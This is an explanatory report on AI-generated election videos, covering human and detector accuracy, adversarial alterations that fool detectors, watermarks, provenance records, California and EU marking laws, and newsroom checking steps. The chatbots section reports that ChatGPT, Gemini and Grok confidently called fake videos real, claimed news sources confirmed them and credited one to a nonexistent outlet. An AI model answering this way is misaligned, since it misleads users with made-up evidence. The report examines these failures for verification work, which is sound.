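Participants in the study by Shykula and colleagues called 52.6% of the generated clips fake, but only 24% of the real ones. If they had been unable to tell the difference, the two rates would have been about the same. The paper's description of 52.6% as barely above chance therefore understates how well they did.

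For some generators, though, participants couldn't tell fake videos from real ones. When the LTX 2.3 model started from the first frame of a real video, they recognised only 25.2% of the results as fake, almost exactly the rate at which they doubted real footage. They recognised 47.5% of clips from Veo 3.1, 58.5% from Kling 3.0 and 76.5% from Grok Imagine. Each figure is based on 107 to 132 answers, so it could be off by eight or nine percentage points either way.

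The effect of a starting image is less clear than the LTX result suggests. With LTX 2.3 and Wan 2.2, clips that began from a real frame were about 20 points harder to recognise than clips the same model made from text. With HunyuanVideo 1.5, there was hardly any difference. Sarfraz and colleagues found the opposite, with viewers recognising 79% of the clips made from a starting image and 43% of those made from text. But they had six clips of each kind, and they used Veo 3 to make the text clips and an older LTX model to animate the images, so the gap may reflect the models.

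People also doubt real footage. In Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment, viewers called about half of the real nature clips AI-generated. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some participants who watched an unaltered video said it had been digitally altered. Exposure to AI video may increase this doubt. In *Seeing is not believing*, an experiment with 100 people, those who first watched clearly labelled AI videos reported more doubt about real ones. If these rates carried over to genuine footage of a ballot count, a quarter to a third of viewers would think it was fake.

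People appeared more capable in two other experiments. *FakeParts* (2025) reports that 80 people judged 75.3% of clips correctly, more than any automated detector in the comparison. However, many of those fakes had obvious changes of visual style, and clips from Veo 2 were harder. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers reliably identified synthetic clips, but they had to choose between two clips, whereas people scrolling through a feed have no matching real clip for comparison. Choosing from a pair is easier than judging one clip. Under the standard model of such judgments, someone who judges 63% of single clips correctly would choose correctly from about 68% of pairs.

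Confidence is a poor guide to who is good at this. Xue and colleagues' participants predicted on average that they would get 61.9% right, very close to the truth. The weakest quarter got 45% but had expected 59%, while the strongest quarter got 82% and had expected 64%. Part of this pattern is luck. With 18 clips each, chance alone would spread people's scores by

√(0.625 × 0.375 / 18) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points (one standard deviation), and the actual spread was 14. Many people in the bottom quarter were probably unlucky as well as unskilled, and would do better on another 18 clips.

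Participants who were surer than their accuracy justified were more willing to share videos they took for real and less willing to share those they took for AI. This is a correlation, and participants answered the questions about certainty and sharing on the same screen, so it doesn't show that overconfidence caused these differences.

All three experiments in the table removed the sound and told people to look for AI. Someone watching a ballot clip on a phone gets no such warning, which probably makes mistakes more likely, but they can also see which account posted the clip and read the replies.

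### What chatbots answer

Some people who doubt a clip now ask a chatbot about it. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested chatbots for NewsGuard with 20 Sora videos that illustrated false claims. They asked each chatbot whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated, which gave 40 answers per chatbot. They then compared the results for copies with and without Sora's visible watermark.

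| Chatbot | Missed, no visible watermark | Missed, with watermark | Answers that admitted it can't detect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

The test included no real videos, so a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have had a perfect score. The results therefore don't measure how well chatbots separate fakes from real footage. Chomnalez and Marchl also counted a refusal to answer as a miss, which is reasonable from the user's point of view but treats an honest "I can't tell" the same as a confident mistake.

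Some of the mistakes were worse than a wrong guess because the chatbot cited false evidence that the video was real. One video purported to show an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered that news sources confirmed the incident or were consistent with it. Grok attributed another clip to "Sora News", an outlet that doesn't exist, evidently because it mistook the Sora watermark for a broadcaster's logo.

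OpenAI's spokesperson told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated. Google said it had announced verification only for content made with its own AI. In five further tests, Gemini correctly identified images from Google's Nano Banana Pro, probably by using an invisible watermark rather than judging the picture itself.

The Brennan Center's researchers had a similar experience with the fake election pictures that most chatbots failed to recognise. Norden told Hendrix that the chatbots made up stories about the pictures, linked them to events and credited them to real photographers. In August 2026, a California law began to require companies to put identifying data in the images that their tools generate. When the researchers tested the chatbots again, only Gemini looked for this data, and its results improved. It also began telling users to consult other sources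 when the data was inconclusive. In October, the Brennan Center's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that most chatbots still weren't looking for this data.

Chatbots struggle with genuine pictures too. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes a test in which Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten images by photojournalists. According to RNZ (2025), none correctly identified where the photos came from. A published correction doesn't always help. Several models gave Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, misinformation about fake content both before and after it wrote about that content.

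Chatbots can fail to recognise pictures from their own company's generator. Space Daily reports that Gemini called an image of a protest genuine although Google's AI had made it. Rossine Fallorina, a researcher quoted there, says AI models can only produce things that resemble reality and can't tell whether the result is distinguishable from the real thing. That can't be the whole explanation, since detectors are also AI models and some do much better. A simpler explanation, which OpenAI's reply implies, is that companies haven't built their chatbots for this task. Chatbots also don't normally have a list of what the image generator has made.

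Chatbots were much better at judging claims about elections. In a test Ahmed describes, six chatbots consistently rejected false claims about voting machines, mass fraud and non-citizen voting, even when the researchers pressed them. Half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, so chatbots aren't a substitute for an election office's website. But a voter who sees a clip of someone opening mail ballots in October would probably learn more by asking a chatbot when officials may open them than by asking whether the clip is AI-generated.

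### How a detector reaches a verdict

Most detectors base their score on the content of the frames, how that content changes over time, or traces in the compressed file.

A frame-based detector passes each frame through a network that has already learned to represent images, such as CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions. The network converts the frame into a long list of numbers, called features. The simplest detectors then calculate

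s = w·e + b,

where e is the clip's list of features, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and s is the score. Training adjusts w and b so that generated clips score high and real ones low.

Motion-based detectors measure how the features change from one frame to the next, because objects in generated video may move or change shape in slightly unnatural ways. Others use data from the video file itself. A compressed video stores most frames as changes from the previous one, and for each block of pixels it records a motion vector, the position of the best-matching block in the previous frame. These vectors summarise the movement in a clip and take little computation to obtain.

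The detector flags every clip that scores at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, the developers run the detector on real clips and choose a value that only, say, 5% of them reach. A lower threshold catches more generated clips but also raises the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real clips wrongly flagged.

Researchers often measure a detector by the area under the curve, or AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The curve plots the share of generated clips caught against the false-alarm rate, for every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen generated clip a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and a coin toss has .5. A detector below .5 tends to score real clips as more suspicious than generated ones.

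AUC is the same as accuracy in a forced choice between two clips, so it allows a rough comparison with people. On the standard model, the performance of participants in the DF26 experiment was equivalent to an AUC of about .71. The best of the nine detectors that Shykula and colleagues tried on the DF26 clips had an AUC of .697.

### How detectors perform on political video

Cakiroglu and colleagues built CivicBench to test detectors on political scenes. It contains 2,632 real clips of speeches, protests, briefings and legislatures, from sources such as the White House, the US Senate and the Kremlin. It also contains 10,800 generated clips, which eight open models made from the same 1,350 descriptions of invented politicians, parties and countries. The descriptions cover nine kinds of scene, including rallies, debates and newsrooms, but the researchers deliberately left out ballot tampering,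 voter suppression and violence.

The researchers tested six published detectors and their own new one, Tau-Anchor. They had trained all except D3, which needs no training, on a general collection of AI video. The last column below gives the share of generated clips each detector catches when its threshold allows 5% false alarms on CivicBench's real clips.

| Detector | What it reads | AUC | Generated clips caught |
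|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP probe | Frames | .781 | 36.4% |
| STREAM | Compressed file | .714 | 30.9% |
| STREAM-MV | Motion vectors | .602 | 11.1% |
| MV-MobileNet | Motion vectors | .587 | 8.6% |
| D3 | Changes between frames | .475 | 2.8% |
| ReStraV | Frames and how they change | .448 | 0.9% |
| Tau-Anchor | Frames | .941 | 77.9% |

AUC alone can make a detector look more useful than it is. The CLIP probe has an AUC of .781, but it misses almost two thirds of the fakes at a threshold that a fact-checker could accept.

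Published detectors can do well on the general collection, where the CLIP probe had an AUC of .956 and STREAM had .985. The trained detectors seem to have learned features of that collection that don't carry over to political video. For example, ReStraV partly responded to frame rate, which has nothing to do with who or what made the clip.

The published detectors' thresholds didn't work as intended on the political clips either. The thresholds set in training should have given 5% false alarms, but the detectors flagged 10.6 to 15.1% of the real political clips. For clips from the State Department the range was 15.9 to 25.9%, so the false-alarm rate depends a lot on whose footage it is. Tau-Anchor flagged 6.4% of the real clips. Real footage from an election office would probably differ even more from the training clips, since much of it comes from fixed cameras or a livestream, and CivicBench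 has no such footage.

Shykula and colleagues found an even larger drop. The nine detectors they tested had all been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. One scored .943 on a more recent collection of face swaps and talking faces, but .498 on DF26. The highest score on DF26, .697, came from a detector that two of the paper's authors had helped develop.

Old training data explains much of this. When the researchers retrained that best detector on clips from a single open model, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its AUC on Veo 3.1 rose from .766 to .956, though it had not been trained on any Veo clips. Its AUC on Kling 3.0 didn't improve. Training on LTX clips instead made the detector slightly worse on average. Newer data can help a great deal, but it is hard to know in advance which data will help with the next generator. A vendor's accuracy figure from last year may therefore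 be a poor guide to its detector's performance on this year's clips.

People and detectors also fail on different clips. Participants in the DF26 experiment were best at recognising Grok Imagine, yet eight of the nine detectors scored its clips as less suspicious than real ones. The LTX clips that people couldn't tell from real footage were among the easier ones for software, with three detectors reaching AUCs of about .80 to .84. *Deepfake detection* (2020) found a similar mismatch with 120 videos, half of them face swaps. The algorithms it tested struggled with fakes that people found very easy to spot. An obvious glitch is therefore still evidence that a clip was generated, even when a detector gives it a low score.

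### Clips altered to fool a detector

The results so far come from tests in which nobody tried to fool the software. CivicBench also includes tests in which someone alters a clip so slightly that a viewer is unlikely to notice, to make the software mistake a fake for real footage or real footage for a fake.

After the smallest alteration Cakiroglu and colleagues tried, none of the six published detectors still caught more than 4.5% of the generated clips. Four of them also flagged nearly every altered real clip as generated, and the other two flagged 35% and 77%. Earlier detectors designed to resist such alterations did better, but after a change twice as large they still caught no more than 28.9% of the generated clips. One of them also flagged 35.1% of the unaltered real clips at its normal threshold.

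Tau-Anchor held up best. After the larger change it caught 66.8% of the generated clips, and its false alarm rate rose from 8% to 14%. The 8% is above the 5% target because this part of the test used more footage of legislatures, where Tau-Anchor makes more mistakes. The researchers never trained it on CivicBench, which makes the comparison fairer, but they designed the detector and the test together. On real official statements and matching fakes from DF26, its AUC fell to .715, still well above the .462 of the best published detector.

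The attacks were severe because in most of them the attacker knew exactly how the detector worked. A state-backed group might know that, but an ordinary hoaxer with a ballot video wouldn't, and may not expect anyone to run a detector at all.

Making real footage look fake may be the more serious problem for elections. If a genuine recording shows an official breaking the rules, someone who wants to protect that official could alter a copy so that a detector flags it as AI-generated, then circulate it and cite the result to discredit the recording. This is a technical version of the liar's dividend, the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fake. A newsroom would miss this weakness if it tested only whether its detector catches fakes.

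### What a flag is worth to a newsroom

The rarity of fakes is a problem for newsrooms as well as for researchers who count them. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 clips around an election, 20 of them generated, and its detector catches 80% of generated clips. Tau-Anchor caught about that share on CivicBench, twice as much as any other detector in the test.

The detector flags 16 of the 20 generated clips. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags 49 of the 980 real ones, so about one in four of its 65 flags is correct. At 12%, which is typical of the published detectors on political footage, it flags about 118 real clips, and only about one in eight of its roughly 134 flags is correct.

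The same result comes from multiplying odds. Before the test, the odds that a clip is generated are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies the odds by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

0.80 / 0.05 = 16, which gives 16 to 49, or 25%

0.80 / 0.12 ≈ 6.7, which gives 6.7 to 49, or 12%

The result depends heavily on what the newsroom already knows. If an editor has other reasons to think a clip is as likely to be generated as not (odds of 1 to 1), a flag raises the probability to 94% if the detector wrongly flags 5% of real clips, or 87% if it wrongly flags 12%. A detector is therefore much more useful on a clip that already looks doubtful than as a filter on everything that arrives.

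A newsroom that reports every flagged clip as AI-generated would wrongly discredit 49 real videos in the better case, and some of those might be evidence of a problem at a polling place. Treating a flag as a reason to investigate makes more sense. A newsroom could easily have time to investigate 65 clips on election night but not 134.

A newsroom can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate by running it only on footage known to be real, ideally from local election offices and polling places. If the target is a 5% rate, a detector that just meets it would flag about 10 of 200 such clips, while one with a 12% rate would flag about 24. Two hundred clips are enough to notice a serious problem but too few to measure the rate precisely.

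Asking a colleague to review the flagged clips is of limited help. Suppose the colleague is as accurate as the DF26 participants and makes mistakes independently of the software. Of the 65 clips flagged in the better case, the colleague would call about 8 of the 16 generated ones fake, along with about 12 of the 49 real ones. About two in five of the clips the colleague called fake would be generated, but half of the fakes that the detector had caught would be wrongly cleared. Checking the envelopes, the date or the room against official records would help more, because that evidence doesn't depend on how realistic the video looks.

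People may also put too much trust in a clip that passes the detector. In the 5% case, 935 clips pass and four of them are generated, so passing raises the chance that a clip came from a camera only from 98% to 99.6%.

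## Can watermarks and provenance records show where a video came from?

A watermark or provenance record can show that a particular company's tool made a video, but only if the tool added one and it is still there when somebody checks. Finding one is much stronger evidence than a flag from a detector, but its absence means little, because many tools add no mark and platforms often discard them.

Companies mark AI-generated video with visible labels in the picture, invisible watermarks in the pixels, and provenance records, which are signed data attached to the file.

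### The California ballot-box image

On 5 June 2026, people on several social networks shared a picture of a blue-haired person dressed in black, holding several folded papers in front of a ballot box. One post placed the scene in Glendale, California. Three days later, *This image of blue-haired 'California voter' is AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026) identified the picture as made with a Google tool. The picture had Gemini's logo in the bottom right corner. PolitiFact also uploaded it to Gemini and got the reply that Google AI had edited or generated it, because it contained SynthID, Google's invisible watermark.

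Without the watermark, showing that the video was fake would have taken much more work, because someone would have had to prove that an unidentified person had never stood at a ballot box in an unknown location. The visible logo was less useful, since people shared the video as evidence of fraud even though the logo was in it.

A finding that an image was "edited or generated" with Google's AI doesn't prove that the scene was invented, because a real photograph retouched with that AI could give the same result. Someone could exploit this to discredit genuine footage. In this case, there was other evidence that the scene was invented. The lettering on the box was warped and misspelled, and Tuquero found no reports of such an incident.

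### Visible labels

Viewers can read a visible label without special software, but they have to notice it and know what it means. OpenAI's label for Sora was a small logo that bounced around the frame, which made it harder to crop out than a logo in a corner. Several companies soon offered free tools that removed it, according to Chomnalez and Marchl. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that subscribers to Sora's "pro" plan could also download some clips without the logo.

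Most AI-generated posts seem to have no visible label in the picture. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, examined 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and judged that 141 were AI-generated or 3D-rendered. Only 31 of those had a visible mark, which in 14 cases was a small Gemini sign in the corner. Anyone can also paste a logo onto real footage, so neither the presence nor the absence of a visible label is strong evidence of where a video came from.

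### How an invisible watermark works

An invisible watermark changes a large number of pixels by amounts too small to see. In a simple version, a company keeps a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 at random to each pixel. It makes the pixel one brightness level lighter for +1 and one level darker for −1. To test a picture, software calculates

S = (1/N) Σ pᵢ·yᵢ

where N is the number of pixels, pᵢ is the pattern's value at pixel i, and yᵢ is that pixel's brightness relative to the picture's average. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so S is close to 0. In a marked picture, every pixel adds an extra 1 to the sum, so S is close to 1.

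Chance moves S by about σ/√N, where σ is the spread of brightness in the picture. With a spread of 50 levels and a million pixels, this is 0.05, and the signal is 20 times as large. If cropping leaves only a tenth of the picture, the chance variation rises to about 0.16, and the signal is still about six times as large, provided the software can line up the pattern with what is left. A mark spread over the whole picture can therefore survive damage that would destroy a logo.

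SynthID uses neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe an encoder f, which adds the mark to a finished picture x, and a decoder g, which looks for it. The developers train the two together to minimise

E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here τ is a randomly chosen everyday alteration, such as compression, cropping or a photo filter, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a mark, and the second penalises it for finding one in an unmarked picture. The condition on the right keeps the perceived difference d between the original and the marked picture below a limit ε. A higher limit would make the mark easier to detect but also easier to see. To check that the mark is invisible, Google asks people to look for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures.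 It accepts the mark if the rates at which they find flaws don't differ significantly.

After training, the developers set a detection threshold that only a tiny share of unmarked pictures reach. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, found 99.72% of marked images under worst-case alterations, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The next best method found 83.37%. These are Google's own figures for still images, so the rates for compressed video could be lower.

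If watermark detection in video came close to those rates, a positive result would multiply the odds that a clip is AI-made by about 1,000 (0.9972/0.001), compared with 16 for the best detector on political footage. If 20 of every 1,000 clips a newsroom received were AI-made, about 95% of positive results would be correct if all 20 carried a watermark, and 91% if half of them did. A newsroom could reasonably act on a positive result, though it would not quite be proof. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, warns that people can forge watermarks by adding them to media that shouldn't have them.

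SynthID can also carry a payload, a short hidden code that can distinguish between different models or users. A detector's score includes no such code, so even a perfect detector couldn't identify which company's tool made a clip.

Until recently, the public had few ways to look for these marks. On 6 October 2026, Google opened a website where anyone who signs in can upload an image, video or audio file to check for them. For video, the site shows which segments carry the watermark, which could help with a clip that mixes real and generated footage. It recognises only marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. It has daily limits and forbids automated bulk checking, so a newsroom could use it to check a suspicious clip but not to screen every clip it receives.

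### What a signed record proves

Most signed provenance records follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls them Content Credentials. Six organizations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing the standard in 2021. A record can identify the camera that filmed a video, the software that edited it or the AI system that generated it.

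Creating and checking a record takes four steps:

1. The camera or program calculates a hash, a short code derived from the content of the file. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash.
2. It puts the hash into a record, together with statements about how the file was made.
3. It signs the record with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. Anyone who later checks the file uses the matching public key to verify the signature, then recalculates the hash.

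Changing the statements invalidates the signature, and changing the video means the hash no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so that a legitimate edit appears in the file's history.

The Washington Post checked the provenance record on a Sora video and found the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". That is convincing because OpenAI has no obvious reason to claim a video it didn't make. But a valid signature proves only who vouched for the statements in a record and that nobody has altered them since. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) shows that an AI-generated image can carry a valid record describing it as human-edited, so *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) goes too far in saying that the cryptography can assure the information's accuracy.

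A provenance record can hold far more detail than a watermark, but it is much easier to lose. A screenshot copies the picture but not the record, and a platform may drop the record when it processes an upload. Compression also changes the file's hash, so a platform that wanted to preserve the history would have to sign a new record for its own copy. The Microsoft report suggests using both methods, with a watermark that points to the full record so that a checker can recover it.

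### What survives an upload

In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight platforms. All eight removed the provenance record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

That was a single clip, but larger audits also found many failures. In the same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that five platforms had labelled 169 (33%) of its 516 AI-generated posts. It repeated the audit in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). On 21 September, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools and checked for labels a day later.

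| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

Labelling has probably improved, but the two columns aren't directly comparable because the auditors used different tools and the September samples were tiny. Across all four platforms, 36 of the 59 September uploads received a label, with similar rates for videos (20 of 32) and images (16 of 27).

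Some failures occur because platforms don't all read the same kind of record. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that Meta's tool used an older metadata field, which Instagram recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Platforms can also treat files that use the same standard differently. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's. In September, TikTok labelled both files from Gemini but neither of the two from OpenAI, although all four had valid C2PA records.

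Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts to see which marks remained. Most of the attached records were gone, but the marks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools detect had survived. For a fact-checker who has only a copy from social media, a SynthID check is more promising than a search for a C2PA record. But the evidence for video is very limited, because only one of the eight videos in the experiment originally had a SynthID watermark.

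People who upload test videos also leave the marks in place. To check ordinary posts, the researchers searched for terms such as "police", "war" and "trump" and found 43 deepfakes in a sample of 400 posts. Only 14 of them (33%) had a label from the platform. The true share of deepfakes with labels may be lower, since the researchers counted only fakes they could recognise themselves.

### When there is no mark

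If a check finds no SynthID watermark, the video may be real, may come from an AI tool that doesn't use SynthID, or may be a marked video that someone has altered heavily. In the September experiment, the check found no watermark in seven of the eight AI-generated videos. Kling's had a different kind of metadata, and Luma's had only a visible logo. One of the seven came from a developer version of Sora 2, which still worked after OpenAI withdrew the consumer product.

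Suppose an editor thinks a clip is as likely to be generated as real. If half of all generated clips carried a SynthID watermark, failing to find one would lower the probability that the clip was generated from 50% to 33%. If only one in eight carried the watermark, the probability would fall to 47%. It would hardly change for a deliberate fake, because the maker can choose an open-weight model that adds no watermark.

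A missing mark can also make a fake video made without AI seem real. Someone could run a watermark check on the staged Bucks County video, for example, and present the lack of a watermark as proof that the video showed real fraud.

### Signing real footage

Cameras and news organisations can sign authentic footage so that viewers can confirm where it came from. A 2026 analysis by the California State Assembly describes a plan to label all AI-generated content and a significant portion of real content.

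Signed footage could help with false ballot videos that AI marks can't catch. If Delaware County had signed its livestream in 2020, anyone could have compared the cropped clip with a verified original that showed the observers. A signed date on the 2024 press conference in Lancaster County would have exposed the caption that presented it as news from 2026. But signing could backfire with a staged video. A provenance record could have correctly identified the Bucks County clip as camera footage, which might have made the fake more convincing.

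The coalition has hundreds of members, including the Associated Press and the camera makers Sony and Nikon, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that hardware makers have begun to adopt the standard. But membership doesn't show how much footage members sign. Signing also does little for viewers while platforms remove the records, as they did with the Sora video.

Phones matter more than professional cameras here, because a voter or election worker would probably use one to film any real tampering. According to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*, California will require makers of recording devices to offer users the option of a hidden disclosure, but only on devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028. Most phones in use at that year's presidential election will probably be older.

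*From Forensics to Ecosystems* points out that a missing record becomes a reason for suspicion only if nearly everyone signs everything. Before then, people who distrusted unsigned videos would reject a great deal of genuine footage. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at Britain's Open University, described to The Washington Post a "potential dystopia" in which people mistrust every video until someone authenticates it. An official accused of destroying ballots could then dismiss a witness's recording just because it had no signature.

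### Marking duties in California and the EU

California's AI Transparency Act became operative on 2 August 2026. It covers generative AI services that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These services must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate and provide a free tool that can detect it.

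They must also offer users a visible label that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. But users decide whether to include it, according to the statute reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*. Someone making a fake ballot video would leave it out, so only the hidden disclosure could help.

From 1 January 2027, large platforms will have to check whether the content they distribute carries provenance data in a widely adopted format. According to the National Law Review, the law also covers websites that offer AI models for download. That could affect how people obtain open-weight models, but it can't add a mark to videos made with copies they already have.

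An investigation by Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS found that some companies were not following the law and that several had not yet provided a detection tool, according to Compliance Week.

The EU's AI Act has a broader marking duty, with no minimum number of users. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and, after an extension that Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* describes, to systems already on the market since 2 December.

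According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), providers don't have to mark output when the AI only assists with standard editing, when it doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied, or when the law authorises its use to investigate crime. The marks must be robust only as far as is technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

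The Act also requires people and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake to disclose this visibly. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, deepfakes include scenes that could plausibly exist, so a video of an invented election worker shredding ballots would probably count. But the Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, and Rijsbosch and colleagues expect this could cover a large share of social media users. Someone who made a ballot video at home as a hobby might not have to label it, even though a campaign consultant who made the same video for a client would.

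## How do newsrooms and election offices check a ballot video?

Checkers first try to find out where a ballot video came from. Then they compare what it shows with the records and materials of the election office where the tampering supposedly happened. The comparison is usually more decisive, but it requires the name of a place. If a video has no place name, watermark or label, checkers can often conclude only that they found no evidence the event happened.

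In an invented example, a reporter at a regional newspaper sees an eight-second clip on X two weeks before an election. It shows a woman in a grey cardigan at a folding table in a windowless room, taking white envelopes from a plastic tray and feeding them into a shredder. The caption reads "This is what happens to your vote" and names no county or state. The clip is AI-generated, but the reporter doesn't know that.

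### The earliest copy

The reporter first saves the file, because posts can disappear. Poynter (2026), a journalism institute, recommends downloading the original instead of recording the screen, because a recording has lower quality and loses the data attached to the file.

The next step is to find the first upload and the person who posted it. Tuquero told Poynter that advanced searches on social media can identify the original poster and show whether the account has shared dubious material before. The first upload can quickly settle whether the video is real if it still has an AI label or a comedy disclaimer.

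In the example, the oldest copy the reporter can find is on TikTok, posted 19 hours before the one on X. The TikTok copy has no label. The account that posted it is nine days old and has no other posts, and its owner doesn't answer messages. That looks suspicious, but a frightened election worker with real footage might also open a new account and avoid journalists. An older copy could also exist in a private chat that the reporter can't search.

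### Matching frames

A reverse image search looks for copies of a picture. The reporter uploads a few still frames from the clip to a service such as Google Lens. According to the Texas Tribune, the results can help show whether an image appeared earlier on another site, when it first appeared, and whether someone took it out of context. The research group Bellingcat, in a guide on the website of GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, recommends the guide's methods particularly for catching footage recycled from earlier events.

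What a search can find depends on how the video came about.

| Kind of video | Original to find | Check most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | An earlier post with the true place and date | Frame search |
| Edited | The uncut footage | Frame search, or the office's own recording |
| Staged | Only the makers' own recording | Comparison with real ballots and envelopes |
| Generated | None | AI label or watermark, or official records if someone names a county |

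A generated video has no real footage behind it, so a search may find copies of the clip but can't find an original recording. But if the maker started from a real photograph, a search for the first frame might find that photograph.

The reporter's search finds only the two known copies. This does little to show whether the clip is generated or real, because it makes both more likely. Suppose that of 100 suspicious ballot clips, 50 are miscaptioned or edited, 20 are staged, 20 are generated and 10 are real and new. If searches find the source of 40 of the 50 miscaptioned or edited clips and of none of the others, 60 clips have no match. Of these, 20 are generated and 10 are real, so the share of generated clips has risen from 20% to 33% and the share of real ones from 10% to 17%.

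### Marks of origin

The reporter checks the file for a SynthID watermark and a C2PA record and finds neither. Clips from many open-weight models and ordinary phones would also lack both, so their absence doesn't show whether the video is real. A detector gives the clip a score of 88%. Detectors make too many mistakes with political video for the score to settle the question, but it is a reason to keep checking.

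In the Poynter article, Henk van Ess, who trains journalists in online investigation, advises running several detectors and comparing the results. This helps less if the detectors were trained on similar clips, because they may make the same mistakes. Tuquero consults academic specialists when a suspicious clip has no obvious faults.

### Place and date

Investigators work out where a video was filmed by comparing its shopfronts, road markings and utility poles with Google Street View. They can estimate the time of day from the angle of the shadows. Details like these showed that the taxi clip, supposedly filmed in the United States, was filmed in a Montreal suburb.

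The shredder clip shows no window, readable sign or clock. The wall socket is an American type, so the room could be anywhere in the United States, or possibly in another country.

Checkers can answer some useful questions without software. Van Ess estimates that 60 to 70% of visual forensics is human work, and one of his questions is whether people in a video behave naturally. In this video, the camera is at head height about two metres from the table, yet the woman never looks at it. If the video were real, she would seem to be committing a crime in front of someone openly filming her. That makes it less believable, but a hidden camera or a careless accomplice could explain her behaviour.

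Matching a video to a real location proves less than it used to, because either the footage or the event could still be false. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, by staff of the human rights group WITNESS, describes a video said to show an Israeli strike on a street in Tajrish, Iran. Some fact-checkers matched the buildings and declared the video genuine. AI-detection specialists found blurred patches and a blast that behaved oddly, which suggested that someone had altered the footage, though nobody disputed that the strike had happened.

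Asking a chatbot where a video was filmed can mislead the person checking it. When the WITNESS researchers gave ChatGPT an AI-generated clip labelled as security footage from the Gaza border, it suggested two real border crossings and didn't identify the scene as artificial.

### Envelopes, officials and ballot counts

The wrong envelopes exposed the Bucks County video, but someone had labelled it with a town's name. America 2.0's *Election 2026* (2026) puts the number of American election jurisdictions at more than 10,000. Their envelopes differ. The envelopes in the shredder clip have a blue stripe and a grey smear where the address should be. The smear could be text that a video generator failed to render, or just compression. Without a county, the reporter has no real envelope to compare with those in the clip.

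Six hours later, a radio host reposts the clip and says it comes from Alder County, which is also invented. The reporter can now phone the county election office. An official there sends a photograph of the county's yellow return envelopes and says nobody on the staff matches the woman.

This is good evidence against the radio host's version, but the original caption didn't name a county, and the next person to share the clip can name a different one. Ruling out the whole country would take more than 10,000 denials. Officials can speed this up by asking one another. *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2024) describes exercises whose participants noted that group chats help officials check in with their peers.

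An accused office also has an interest in denying the accusation, so the reporter asks for records that an outsider can examine. Alder County's log shows that it had received 4,212 return envelopes by the evening before the clip appeared. Staff have accepted 4,105, rejected 38 and set aside 69 for signature checks:

4,105 + 38 + 69 = 4,212

If someone had shredded ten logged envelopes, a count of those still in the building would be ten lower than the number logged. Observers from both parties can repeat that count.

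An envelope that someone destroyed before staff recorded it won't appear in the log. Many voters never return their ballots, so a gap between ballots sent out and ballots returned doesn't show that any were destroyed. The affected voters might notice, since many states let people look up whether their ballot has arrived. An audit after the election probably wouldn't help, because it typically compares the machine count with the surviving paper ballots.

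### The masked-police video

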